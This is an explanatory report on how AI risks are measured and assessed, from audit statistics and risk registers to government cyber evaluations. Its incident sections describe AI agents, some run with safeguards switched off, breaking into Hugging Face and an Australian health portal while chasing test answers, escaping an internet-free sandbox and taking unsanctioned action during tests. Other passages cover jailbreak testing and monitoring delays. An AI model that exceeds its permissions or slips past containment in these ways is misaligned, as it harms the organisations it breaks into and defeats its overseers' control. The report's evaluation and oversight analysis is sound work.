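Officials can withhold evidence of present harms as well as of long-term risks. Between January and March 2026, the agency that runs US Medicare wrote to four of the six companies in its approval pilot about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The public saw the letters only on 27 October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for records (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). But releasing such letters carries little risk for the public, because nothing in them would help anyone to harm a patient.

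A full account of how a model broke into control software would help attackers. When researchers announced the PHP flaws, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them in the first 45 minutes. People who test models for dangerous abilities therefore have good reason to publish their results without their methods. Outsiders then can't repeat the tests and have to trust the people who ran them.

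### Measuring a gap in loan decisions

In a hypothetical example of measuring a present harm, an auditor draws 1,000 loan decisions from each of two groups of applicants and checks every refusal against the bank's own criteria. The bank wrongly refused 80 applicants in the first group (8%) and 120 in the second (12%), a gap of 4 percentage points.

Another sample would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error, which measures this sampling variation, is

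√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134,

or 1.34 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated in this way would contain the true gap. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The auditor can estimate how many people the gap affects. If the bank makes 50,000 decisions a year about the second group, the gap amounts to roughly 2,000 extra wrongful refusals, and plausibly between 700 and 3,300. With ten times as many files in each group, the interval for the gap would narrow to between 3.2 and 4.8 percentage points. Even then, the audit would not explain why the gap exists, and its finding would depend on the auditor correctly judging which refusals were wrongful, but anyone who doubted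 the finding could take another sample.

### What no failures in 300 tests means

Most tests for a rare but severe failure end without one. Statisticians interpret a run of clean tests with a shortcut called the rule of three. If the chance of failure in each use is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 independent tests without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with the evidence at the 95% level.

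That is a weak assurance for a widely used product. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a run of 300 tests would find no failures 99.7% of the time, yet the developer should expect ten failures in a million uses. Ruling out any rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests, which is practical if each test is a short question but very expensive if each requires an AI agent to work for a day. Ten failures in a million uses may be tolerable if they are spelling mistakes, but not if one of them could cut off a city's power.

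The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the result of one test does not affect the chance of failure in the next. Neither assumption holds when someone is searching for the weakness. Even if only one in a billion ordinary requests would trigger a flaw, an attacker who has found the right request can send it every time and share it with others. The failure rate for that attacker is then close to 100%.

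PHP illustrates the difference. According to Wiz, at least one of the two flaws affected every version released in the past decade. Ten years of ordinary website visits provided almost no evidence of these flaws, because ordinary visitors do not probe for them. The Vanguard USA reported that researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks in early August 2026, and that OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws separately. Once the tools were good enough, several groups succeeded within months of one another.

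Attackers do not choose targets at random either. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had singled out 240 of about 19,000 devices, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). A random sample of 240 of those devices would have included only about three of the targets.

For risks of this kind, the testers' skill and persistence matter more than the number of tests. If good testers find no weakness in a month, they still do not know what an attacker with a better model could find.

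### The agent breaches of 2026

Several of these difficulties arose in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reported that the company suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a model with no restrictions. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards for an internal test of cyber skills, and the agents had gone looking for the answers. Anyone keeping a register of incidents would have first classified the event as hostile use, then reclassified it as loss of control five days later.

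The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs.

OpenAI had tests suggesting that its models could carry out long cyber operations, and it concluded from the breach that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The breach strengthened the evidence because the agents got into a working company's systems with live defenders on watch. It also showed that OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn of its significance. The alert that exposed the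 full incident came on 19 July.

Analysts cannot estimate a breach rate from one incident. They also need to know how many similar runs ended without a breach and how many had smaller ones. The Decoder reported that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has asked developers for access to find out how often comparable incidents occurred during training. The rate might be much lower if safeguards were not reduced. The incident also does not show how much damage a deliberate attacker could do. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and an attacker with the same ability who wanted to ruin Hugging Face might have done far more.

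The break-in at an Australian government website was smaller still. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into a health statistics portal that held only aggregate data. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and began an inquiry that will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned the agent might have affected three other health-related sites.

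Even the date of the breach is uncertain. ABC News reported that Albanese gave it as 18 July, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gave 18 June, and Hindustan Times also placed it in June. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a generic address. Australian security agencies had not noticed it. If OpenAI had not reviewed its own logs and reported the breach, there would still be no official record of AI agents breaking into Australian government systems.

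The breach did little damage compared with the 11,413 privacy incidents at Services Australia in one year. The defence minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the worry was that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The breach would rank near the bottom of a register ordered by harm, although it may be more informative about future systems than thousands of stolen passwords.

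In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later, but the run continued for more than two hours, according to Mediafax and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The damage was trivial, but the delay is useful evidence for anyone writing a containment standard. OpenAI also found that staff reviewing earlier alerts had sometimes wrongly assumed that an agent had not reached the internet because it failed to get the information it was looking for, so earlier counts were probably too low.

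Most of this evidence comes from the company whose agents caused the incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases and introduced an internal process for reporting others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes deadlines of six or twelve business days for simpler cases and none for complicated ones. In late September the company said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' actions, and by mid-October the total had passed 100. Much of that increase may reflect OpenAI searching old logs more thoroughly. Burnham's comparison of AI-assisted attacks in November with those of the previous six months calls for the same caution, since officials may also have become better at recognising them.

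### The PHP shutdown

The PHP developers released a fix on 21 October 2026, and US authorities told organisations to install it immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Government websites went offline in countries including Australia, Finland and the Netherlands, according to *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Japanese banks also took services down, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

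The known damage from attacks was much smaller and took time to establish. On 22 October Cloudflare was counting millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Four days later the US cyber agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, while @IT counted 25 devices, including management servers. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that one security company said a European government had fallen victim, then withdrew the claim. By early November nobody had confirmed a mass compromise.

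So most of the visible disruption came from the precautions. The 32 British services would appear in a register of outages but not in one of cyberattacks, and neither register would measure how much harm the shutdown prevented. The closest thing to a comparison group is the owners who did nothing. Nearly a week after the fix, 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions, and over 60 million more did not reveal their version. The lack of mass break-ins among them suggests that the attack was hard to carry out on most systems, which is also Kaspersky's explanation. This evidence is rough, because some of those services sit behind firewalls that block known attacks, others may not interest attackers, and a careful intruder may not have been noticed yet.

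PHP showed how much exposure very different organisations can share. Banks, ministries and a Pokémon sleep tracker all had to respond to the same two flaws in the same week. An analyst who estimated the risk to each separately and assumed failures would be spread out over time would have badly underestimated the chance of many failing at once.

Small AI incidents can't be used to predict large ones. Seismologists can make such predictions about earthquakes because long records show a fairly stable relation between the number of small quakes and the number of large ones. The records of AI incidents cover only a few months, the models change during that time, and a catastrophe might need a motive or a target that none of the small cases involved. The 2026 events make it more believable that an AI agent could get into an electricity company's computers, but they provide very little information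 about whether it could keep the power off for a week.

Governments have had to act before anyone could settle such questions. Three days after the PHP fix, the UK government promised another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The breaches and the PHP flaws support spending on cyber defence and on the control of agents, but they don't show whether AI could help someone make a pathogen, so the case for the laboratory needs other evidence.

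## How do governments assess harms that have not yet happened?

The UK's National Risk Register offers some support for the country's planned biological laboratory. It puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5–25% over five years, and gives it the top score for impact. But these ratings cover any new pathogen, and the register does not separately estimate how much AI adds to the risk. To fill gaps like this, officials combine scores, scenarios, expert opinion and models of how an attack might unfold.

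### Risk registers

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, the process starts with a wide consultation of experts inside and outside government. One department or other public body then takes responsibility for each risk. It works from a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely extremes are excluded, and scores it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood bands range from below 0.2% to above 25%. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two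 for malicious threats, which can change much more quickly. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge the results, and each risk is then plotted on a five-by-five grid.

AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The guide says that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the barrier to entry for attackers, and the owners of other risks have to show how AI affects those risks. The 2026 edition added attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that all three received a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions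 of pounds.

The main weakness is that the probability bands are wide. If AI tripled the chance of an attack on a water company from 7% to 21%, the score would stay the same because both figures fall in the 5–25% band. The labels can also mislead, since the guide calls that band "high" whereas Infosecurity Magazine reported its label as "highly unlikely". The method also deliberately leaves out extreme scenarios, which suits floods better than loss of control of AI, because experts disagree about which loss-of-control scenarios are plausible.

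In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the existing register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. The new entries that the July guide describes do not include loss of control.

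GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed AI risk assessments by the federal agencies that help protect critical infrastructure sectors. Most of the assessments identified threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but all except one left out likelihood. Without it, officials have no way to rank a severe but unlikely attack against a milder one that they expect, although leaving it out may be more honest than inventing a number.

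### Chronic risks and horizon scanning

The UK government uses a different method for slower dangers. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 long-term challenges, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. It gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that conventional scoring works less well for risks that persist for years and affect many systems at once. Analysts first review the literature and have other experts challenge their reading of it. They then use scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop, and finally map which other risks it could aggravate.

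The AI entry links AI to seven other risks, including fraud, cyberattack and chemical or biological attack. Its short-term concerns are disinformation and easier access to AI for less sophisticated attackers, and its longer-term concerns are job losses and an arms race between countries. It does not mention loss of control, although it warns that AI could outpace safety measures. It lists present harms, such as biased decisions and child sexual abuse material, alongside the long-term risks without indicating which deserves more money.

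*Horizon scanning*, the organised search for early signs of change, informs this kind of work. The analysis includes an exercise that any organisation can run. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It traces the consequences two to three years ahead, three to five years ahead, and up to twenty years ahead, then decides what to change now. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware increases while a skills shortage leaves firms unable to hire cybersecurity staff.

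The UK government has also written five scenarios for AI in 2030, which run from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quoted an official who hoped departments would use them as a shared baseline. A department can check whether a plan, such as one for retraining workers, would still make sense in all five. If the plan fails in two, officials know which conditions it can't handle, but the test doesn't show how likely those conditions are.

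### Structured expert judgement

When officials need a probability but have no records to base it on, they can ask experts for an estimate. In the Delphi method, organisers precisely define the event and the time period, and each expert first gives an estimate in private so that a senior figure doesn't influence the others. The experts then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and can revise their own. After a few rounds, the organisers report the median and spread of the estimates.

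*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied this method to 24 types of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They considered AI users and other affected people the most exposed, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for acting.

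The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so a 10% chance of "catastrophe" may be far less terrible than it sounds. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Probably few people who give 10% for each risk would accept 85% for the set. The risks overlap, so the combined probability is lower, but it can't be calculated from the answers.

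*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, who wanted estimates from people who understand both AI and the field at risk, such as virology or grid control. Such experts are scarce. Good general forecasters might substitute for some of them. Language models can also play the experts, which costs little and has produced estimates close to human ones in some studies. But a model's answers depend on its training data, and using AI to judge the danger of AI is circular. Policymakers may not trust the estimates even when they are accurate.

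### Threat modelling

Experts can estimate the likelihood of a single step towards a catastrophe much more easily than the likelihood of the catastrophe itself. Analysts use *threat modelling* to identify these steps. They work out who might attack, what the attackers want, which targets they could reach and by what route, and then mark the points at which the attack could fail. The result is a set of attack paths and weak points. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the International AI Safety Report recommends threat modelling for finding vulnerabilities, alongside capability tests and incident reporting.

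Cyber security has the best materials for assessing future harms. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists tactics that intruders have used, so analysts in different countries can describe an attack in the same terms. Past incidents also help analysts identify the attackers. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting systems in the year to May 2026, and attributed about 75% of them to state actors, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A model limited to criminal gangs would miss most of these incidents.

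There is no comparable catalogue for biological weapons or loss of control. A threat model also covers only the attacks that its builders imagine. In the PHP case, the security team had seen the flaws but no practical way to exploit them. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that tries to make the search more systematic. Assessors work forwards from an AI system's capabilities and knowledge to possible harms, then backwards from the harms to what would make them possible. The framework produces bands of risk with the assumptions written down, so a reader can at least see what the assessors considered.

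### From a threat model to a number

Probabilistic models quantify a threat model. The method became established in 1975 with the US Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident into smaller failures. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Engineers often had data on failure rates for pumps and valves, even though they had very little on meltdowns.

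To assess the risk of an AI-enabled attack, analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how large the loss is if every step succeeds. They make these estimates once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. Jackson and colleagues review a method by Murray and colleagues in which experts translate a model's test scores into changes in these probabilities. A computer then draws values from each expert's range many thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

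A *Bayesian network* is a more flexible version that represents how each factor depends on others. For example, better monitoring might make it harder both to enter a computer system and to stay in it. Analysts can update the Bayesian network when new evidence arrives. However, they must estimate many probabilities, and the standard form cannot represent feedback, such as when defenders respond to an attack and the attackers then change tactics.

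### Illustration: five attempts a year

The following figures are invented. Suppose attackers try five times a year to black out a large region. Each probability in the table assumes that the previous step succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the electricity company's network | 20% | 40% |
| Reach the control system | 10% | 20% |
| Cause a serious blackout | 50% | 50% |
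| All three | 1% | 4% |

AI doubles the chance of success at two steps, so it quadruples the chance for the whole attack. If each successful attack costs £2 billion, the added expected loss is

5 × (0.04 − 0.01) × £2 billion = £300 million a year.

The actual loss would be zero in most years. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 5% to 18%. Over the two years that the British register uses for malicious acts, it rises from about 10% to 33%, which moves the risk from the second-highest likelihood band to the highest.

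If the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the loss could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the £300 million estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27. The true figure would be about £11 million if all three were three times too high and £8.1 billion if all three were three times too low, a 729-fold range.

These limits assume that all three errors point the same way, which is rather pessimistic. If the errors are independent, and each factor of three marks a 95% range on a ratio scale, the combined 95% range is narrower, at roughly £45 million to £2 billion. But independence is a strong assumption, because an analyst who underestimates how much AI helps attackers may well also underestimate how many people will attempt an attack.

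Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. A safeguard that costs £5 million a year and halves the added risk is worth buying even at the bottom of the range, where it saves about £5.6 million. One that costs £10 billion a year is not worth buying for this purpose alone, even at the top. For a safeguard that costs £100 million and halves the added risk, the answer depends on whether the true figure is above £200 million, which the model can't determine.

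It can also help officials choose between safeguards. Manual switches that halve the chance of a blackout once an intruder reaches the control system would halve the added loss, while a police operation that cut attempts by a fifth would reduce it by only a fifth. If the two cost the same, the switches are better value whether the total is £11 million or £8.1 billion, provided the estimates of their effects are about right.

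Research could also narrow the range of estimates. Learning any one of the three inputs exactly would cut the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 729 to 81. The number of attempts may be the easiest input to improve, but the NCSC's count of 200 incidents can't simply be used for it, because an incident that affects infrastructure is not necessarily an attempt to cut off the power.

The range cannot support a fixed threshold. If a law imposed extra duties on any model that added more than £500 million a year in expected losses, the developer could defend an estimate below the threshold and the regulator could defend one above it, both using the same method.

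### What the modellers have not settled

That weakness matters because lawmakers have already begun to rely on such models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that neither the code nor the field has defined the term. Several of the people who wrote the paper helped create the methods it compares, which makes its frank account of their limits somewhat more credible.

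The workshop covered catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but not bias or job losses. Participants did not agree on which type of risk model suits which risk, or on how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model looks more realistic, but each added step needs its own estimate, and when most of the estimates are guesses, precision can make the result seem more reliable than it is. Most existing risk models also treat their inputs as independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

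A more basic problem is that any model includes only some of the ways things could go wrong, so participants suspected that many current estimates are lower limits. Such estimates are useful for choosing between safeguards but are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

The data have other problems besides the gap between test scores and real use. Databases of software flaws generally do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, analysts are also losing a baseline for attacks without AI, and may soon need experiments with recruited volunteers to estimate it.

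Nobody knows how to validate these models. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but a model of an AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Participants suggested two partial checks, which are to vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, and to compare one step in the chain with the results of a controlled trial in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, for instance because it omits the route that attackers eventually take.

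There was more agreement that several imperfect models are better than one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models. If models with different assumptions give different estimates of the loss but rank the same safeguards first, officials can act on the ranking.

Questions about who should assess these risks and how to share the findings also remain open. Some participants thought developers should produce the basic risk models and outsiders should check them. They warned against letting one organisation both work for a developer and audit it. They also discussed sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies, and legally protecting those who disclose a danger before there is a fix. They pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares independent models, as an example of an overall assessor, but noted that governments have put political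 pressure on its conclusions.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments is a report that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is its second edition and came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel.

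The executive summary describes the strength of the evidence for each risk in words rather than scores. It separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. It also separates evidence that a harm occurs from evidence of its scale. For example, it describes the use of AI for scams and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on how common or serious it is remain limited. On manipulation, it reports that AI-generated content has matched human writing in experiments, which is a narrower finding than an effect on an election. These descriptions are clear enough for a careful reader, but it is hard to compare a "limited" in one chapter with an "uncertain" in another.

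The writers handle disagreement through several rounds of review. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, then the national panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on the whole report. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, has final responsibility. No government can veto a sentence, which avoids one of the IPCC's problems. In return, governments do not have to accept the findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

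Where experts disagree about the future, the International AI Safety Report gives a range of outcomes. According to the report, AI progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such forecasts, so any range acceptable to both is bound to be wide.

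The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. The narrower scope allows more careful treatment of uncertain risks, but a minister cannot use the report to weigh those risks against the present harms it leaves out.

The International AI Safety Report also dates quickly. In February it reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The team had already published an interim update in October 2025 because it thought an annual report was too slow.

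### Risks without a single culprit

Threat models and event chains usually begin with an attacker or a fault, but some dangers involve neither. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines *structural risks* as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2025) is about the same idea.

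Suppose five electricity companies buy the same AI system for their control rooms, and each cuts its night staff because its competitors have. Each passes its inspection, because an inspector who examines any one company finds a working system and a lawful staffing plan. Then unusual weather causes all five systems to make the same mistake, and too few people are left who can restart the grid by hand.

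To identify risks that span a sector, an assessor would have to study which companies share a supplier, who saves money by cutting a safeguard, and whether people could still take over from the AI. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) argues for examining both the chain of events that makes a society dependent on an AI system and what happens if the system then fails. Analysts usually do this with simulations. They give many simulated companies or people simple rules, let them react to one another, and look for outcomes that no single rule would suggest.

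The assessor would also need to check how well people carry out safety processes, not only whether they complete them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three past technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the pressures that cause the drift also affect how people carry out the processes. OpenAI's experience fits this fairly well, since its staff reviewed alerts but sometimes misread them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that designing a hazard out of a system is better than adding controls around it. In the grid example, that might mean a control system that AI software cannot operate.

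The structural view explains a good deal but is difficult to turn into a test. A simulation's results depend heavily on the rules its builders choose, and almost any accident can look structural afterwards. Google DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create. That division of labour is reasonable only if a government takes on the structural risks. A standard could start by requiring companies to disclose which AI suppliers they depend on and to practise running without them.

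### Whether to act before the evidence is clear

Better methods would narrow the uncertainty, but governments cannot wait for all of them. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the first report from a new United Nations body, warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is the main argument for precaution, because a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't undo a pandemic. Rules also take years to write, so a government that starts only after the first disaster may not have one in force before the second.

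The same uncertainty supports the case against regulating on speculation. If the estimate runs from £11 million to £8.1 billion, officials can justify almost any rule by choosing a number from the upper end, and there is no record to prove them wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Companies build compliance departments around a rule, and large ones may come to favour it because it keeps out smaller rivals. Precaution can also cause harm, since a rule that kept frontier models off the market would have prevented the British pilots that used them to find flaws in government software.

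Governments should probably give more weight to how easily they can reverse a measure than to how frightening the scenario is. A duty to report near misses imposes little burden, is simple to repeal, and would produce the counts of attempts and failures that risk models lack. A licence or a ban does far more damage if the fear proves mistaken, so its supporters should have to show that waiting would remove the chance to act later. This is easier to show for publishing an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that let anyone run it, than for a service that its developer can switch off.

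## How are AI models tested for national security risks?

An AI model's ability is probably the easiest input to a risk model for a government to measure. Testers can put an AI model in a simulated network and see how far it gets, whereas no experiment can show how many groups will try to black out a region next year. AISI and CAISI both publish results from tests of AI models' abilities, and their most detailed public results concern cyberattacks.

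### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's tests of the model and their results.

Testers begin with a threat, in this case an intruder who already has a foothold in an organisation's network and wants to take over the whole network. They then decide which AI ability would make that threat more serious. A model that can carry out a long attack by itself could give one person the output of a skilled team, while one that can only explain how such attacks work adds fairly little to a good textbook. AISI therefore measures whether models can complete dozens of linked steps without help.

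AISI uses two types of task. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, which makes success easy to check. AISI has 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests a single skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment, so it is closer to the attack on a power grid that worries officials.

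Testers also need a version of the model without the filters that usually block dangerous requests from the public, because a low score with the filters on might show only that the filters worked. AISI gets this version through voluntary agreements with developers. In a later exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it too. Testing this way carries its own risk, and during the exercise AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

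*Elicitation* means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers build a *scaffold*, software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. They also set a limit on *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

Testers need a baseline to interpret the score. AISI estimated that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and it ran earlier AI models on the same range. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do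 before April 2025.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. That uncertainty matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, and even at 7%, about half the time. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

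AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. These findings don't establish that the model could bring down a national grid.

### Ability, safeguards and uplift

A test of a model's abilities does not show whether a member of the public could use them, or whether they would help someone who already has a search engine and a library. The first question requires a test of the model's safeguards, and the second requires a test of uplift.

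CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats ability and safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To measure its ability, CAISI compared it with American models whose outer filters were off but which kept the refusals their developers had trained into them. One of the *benchmarks* (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) was ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%, each give or take about one point.

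To measure safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the filters back on. It sent each model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker would presumably leave out the malicious purpose too, so a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is weak evidence that a model's safeguards would stop an attack.

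CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the model's refusals are weak but not that it knows anything dangerous. For any open-weight model, a safeguard test gives only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

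Uplift is closer to actual harm than either of these, and measuring it requires human participants. Researchers typically recruit volunteers with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the AI model. Both attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one, and the difference between their success rates is the uplift.

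Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

or 6.1 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −2 to 22 points. The same result would fit a model that gives no help and one that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. With 500 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 15 points, but the study would cost far more and take longer, and the developer might have replaced the model before it ended.

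Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If that group has last year's open-weight model, the newest model will show less uplift, even though both groups are now more dangerous than they would have been with only a search engine. A government that compared each model only with its predecessor could record a series of small, tolerable increases and miss a large total. NIST's guidance on uplift is still a draft, so American evaluators do not yet have an agreed method. Ability tests are quicker than uplift studies and need no volunteers, which probably explains why governments publish so many more of them.

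### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

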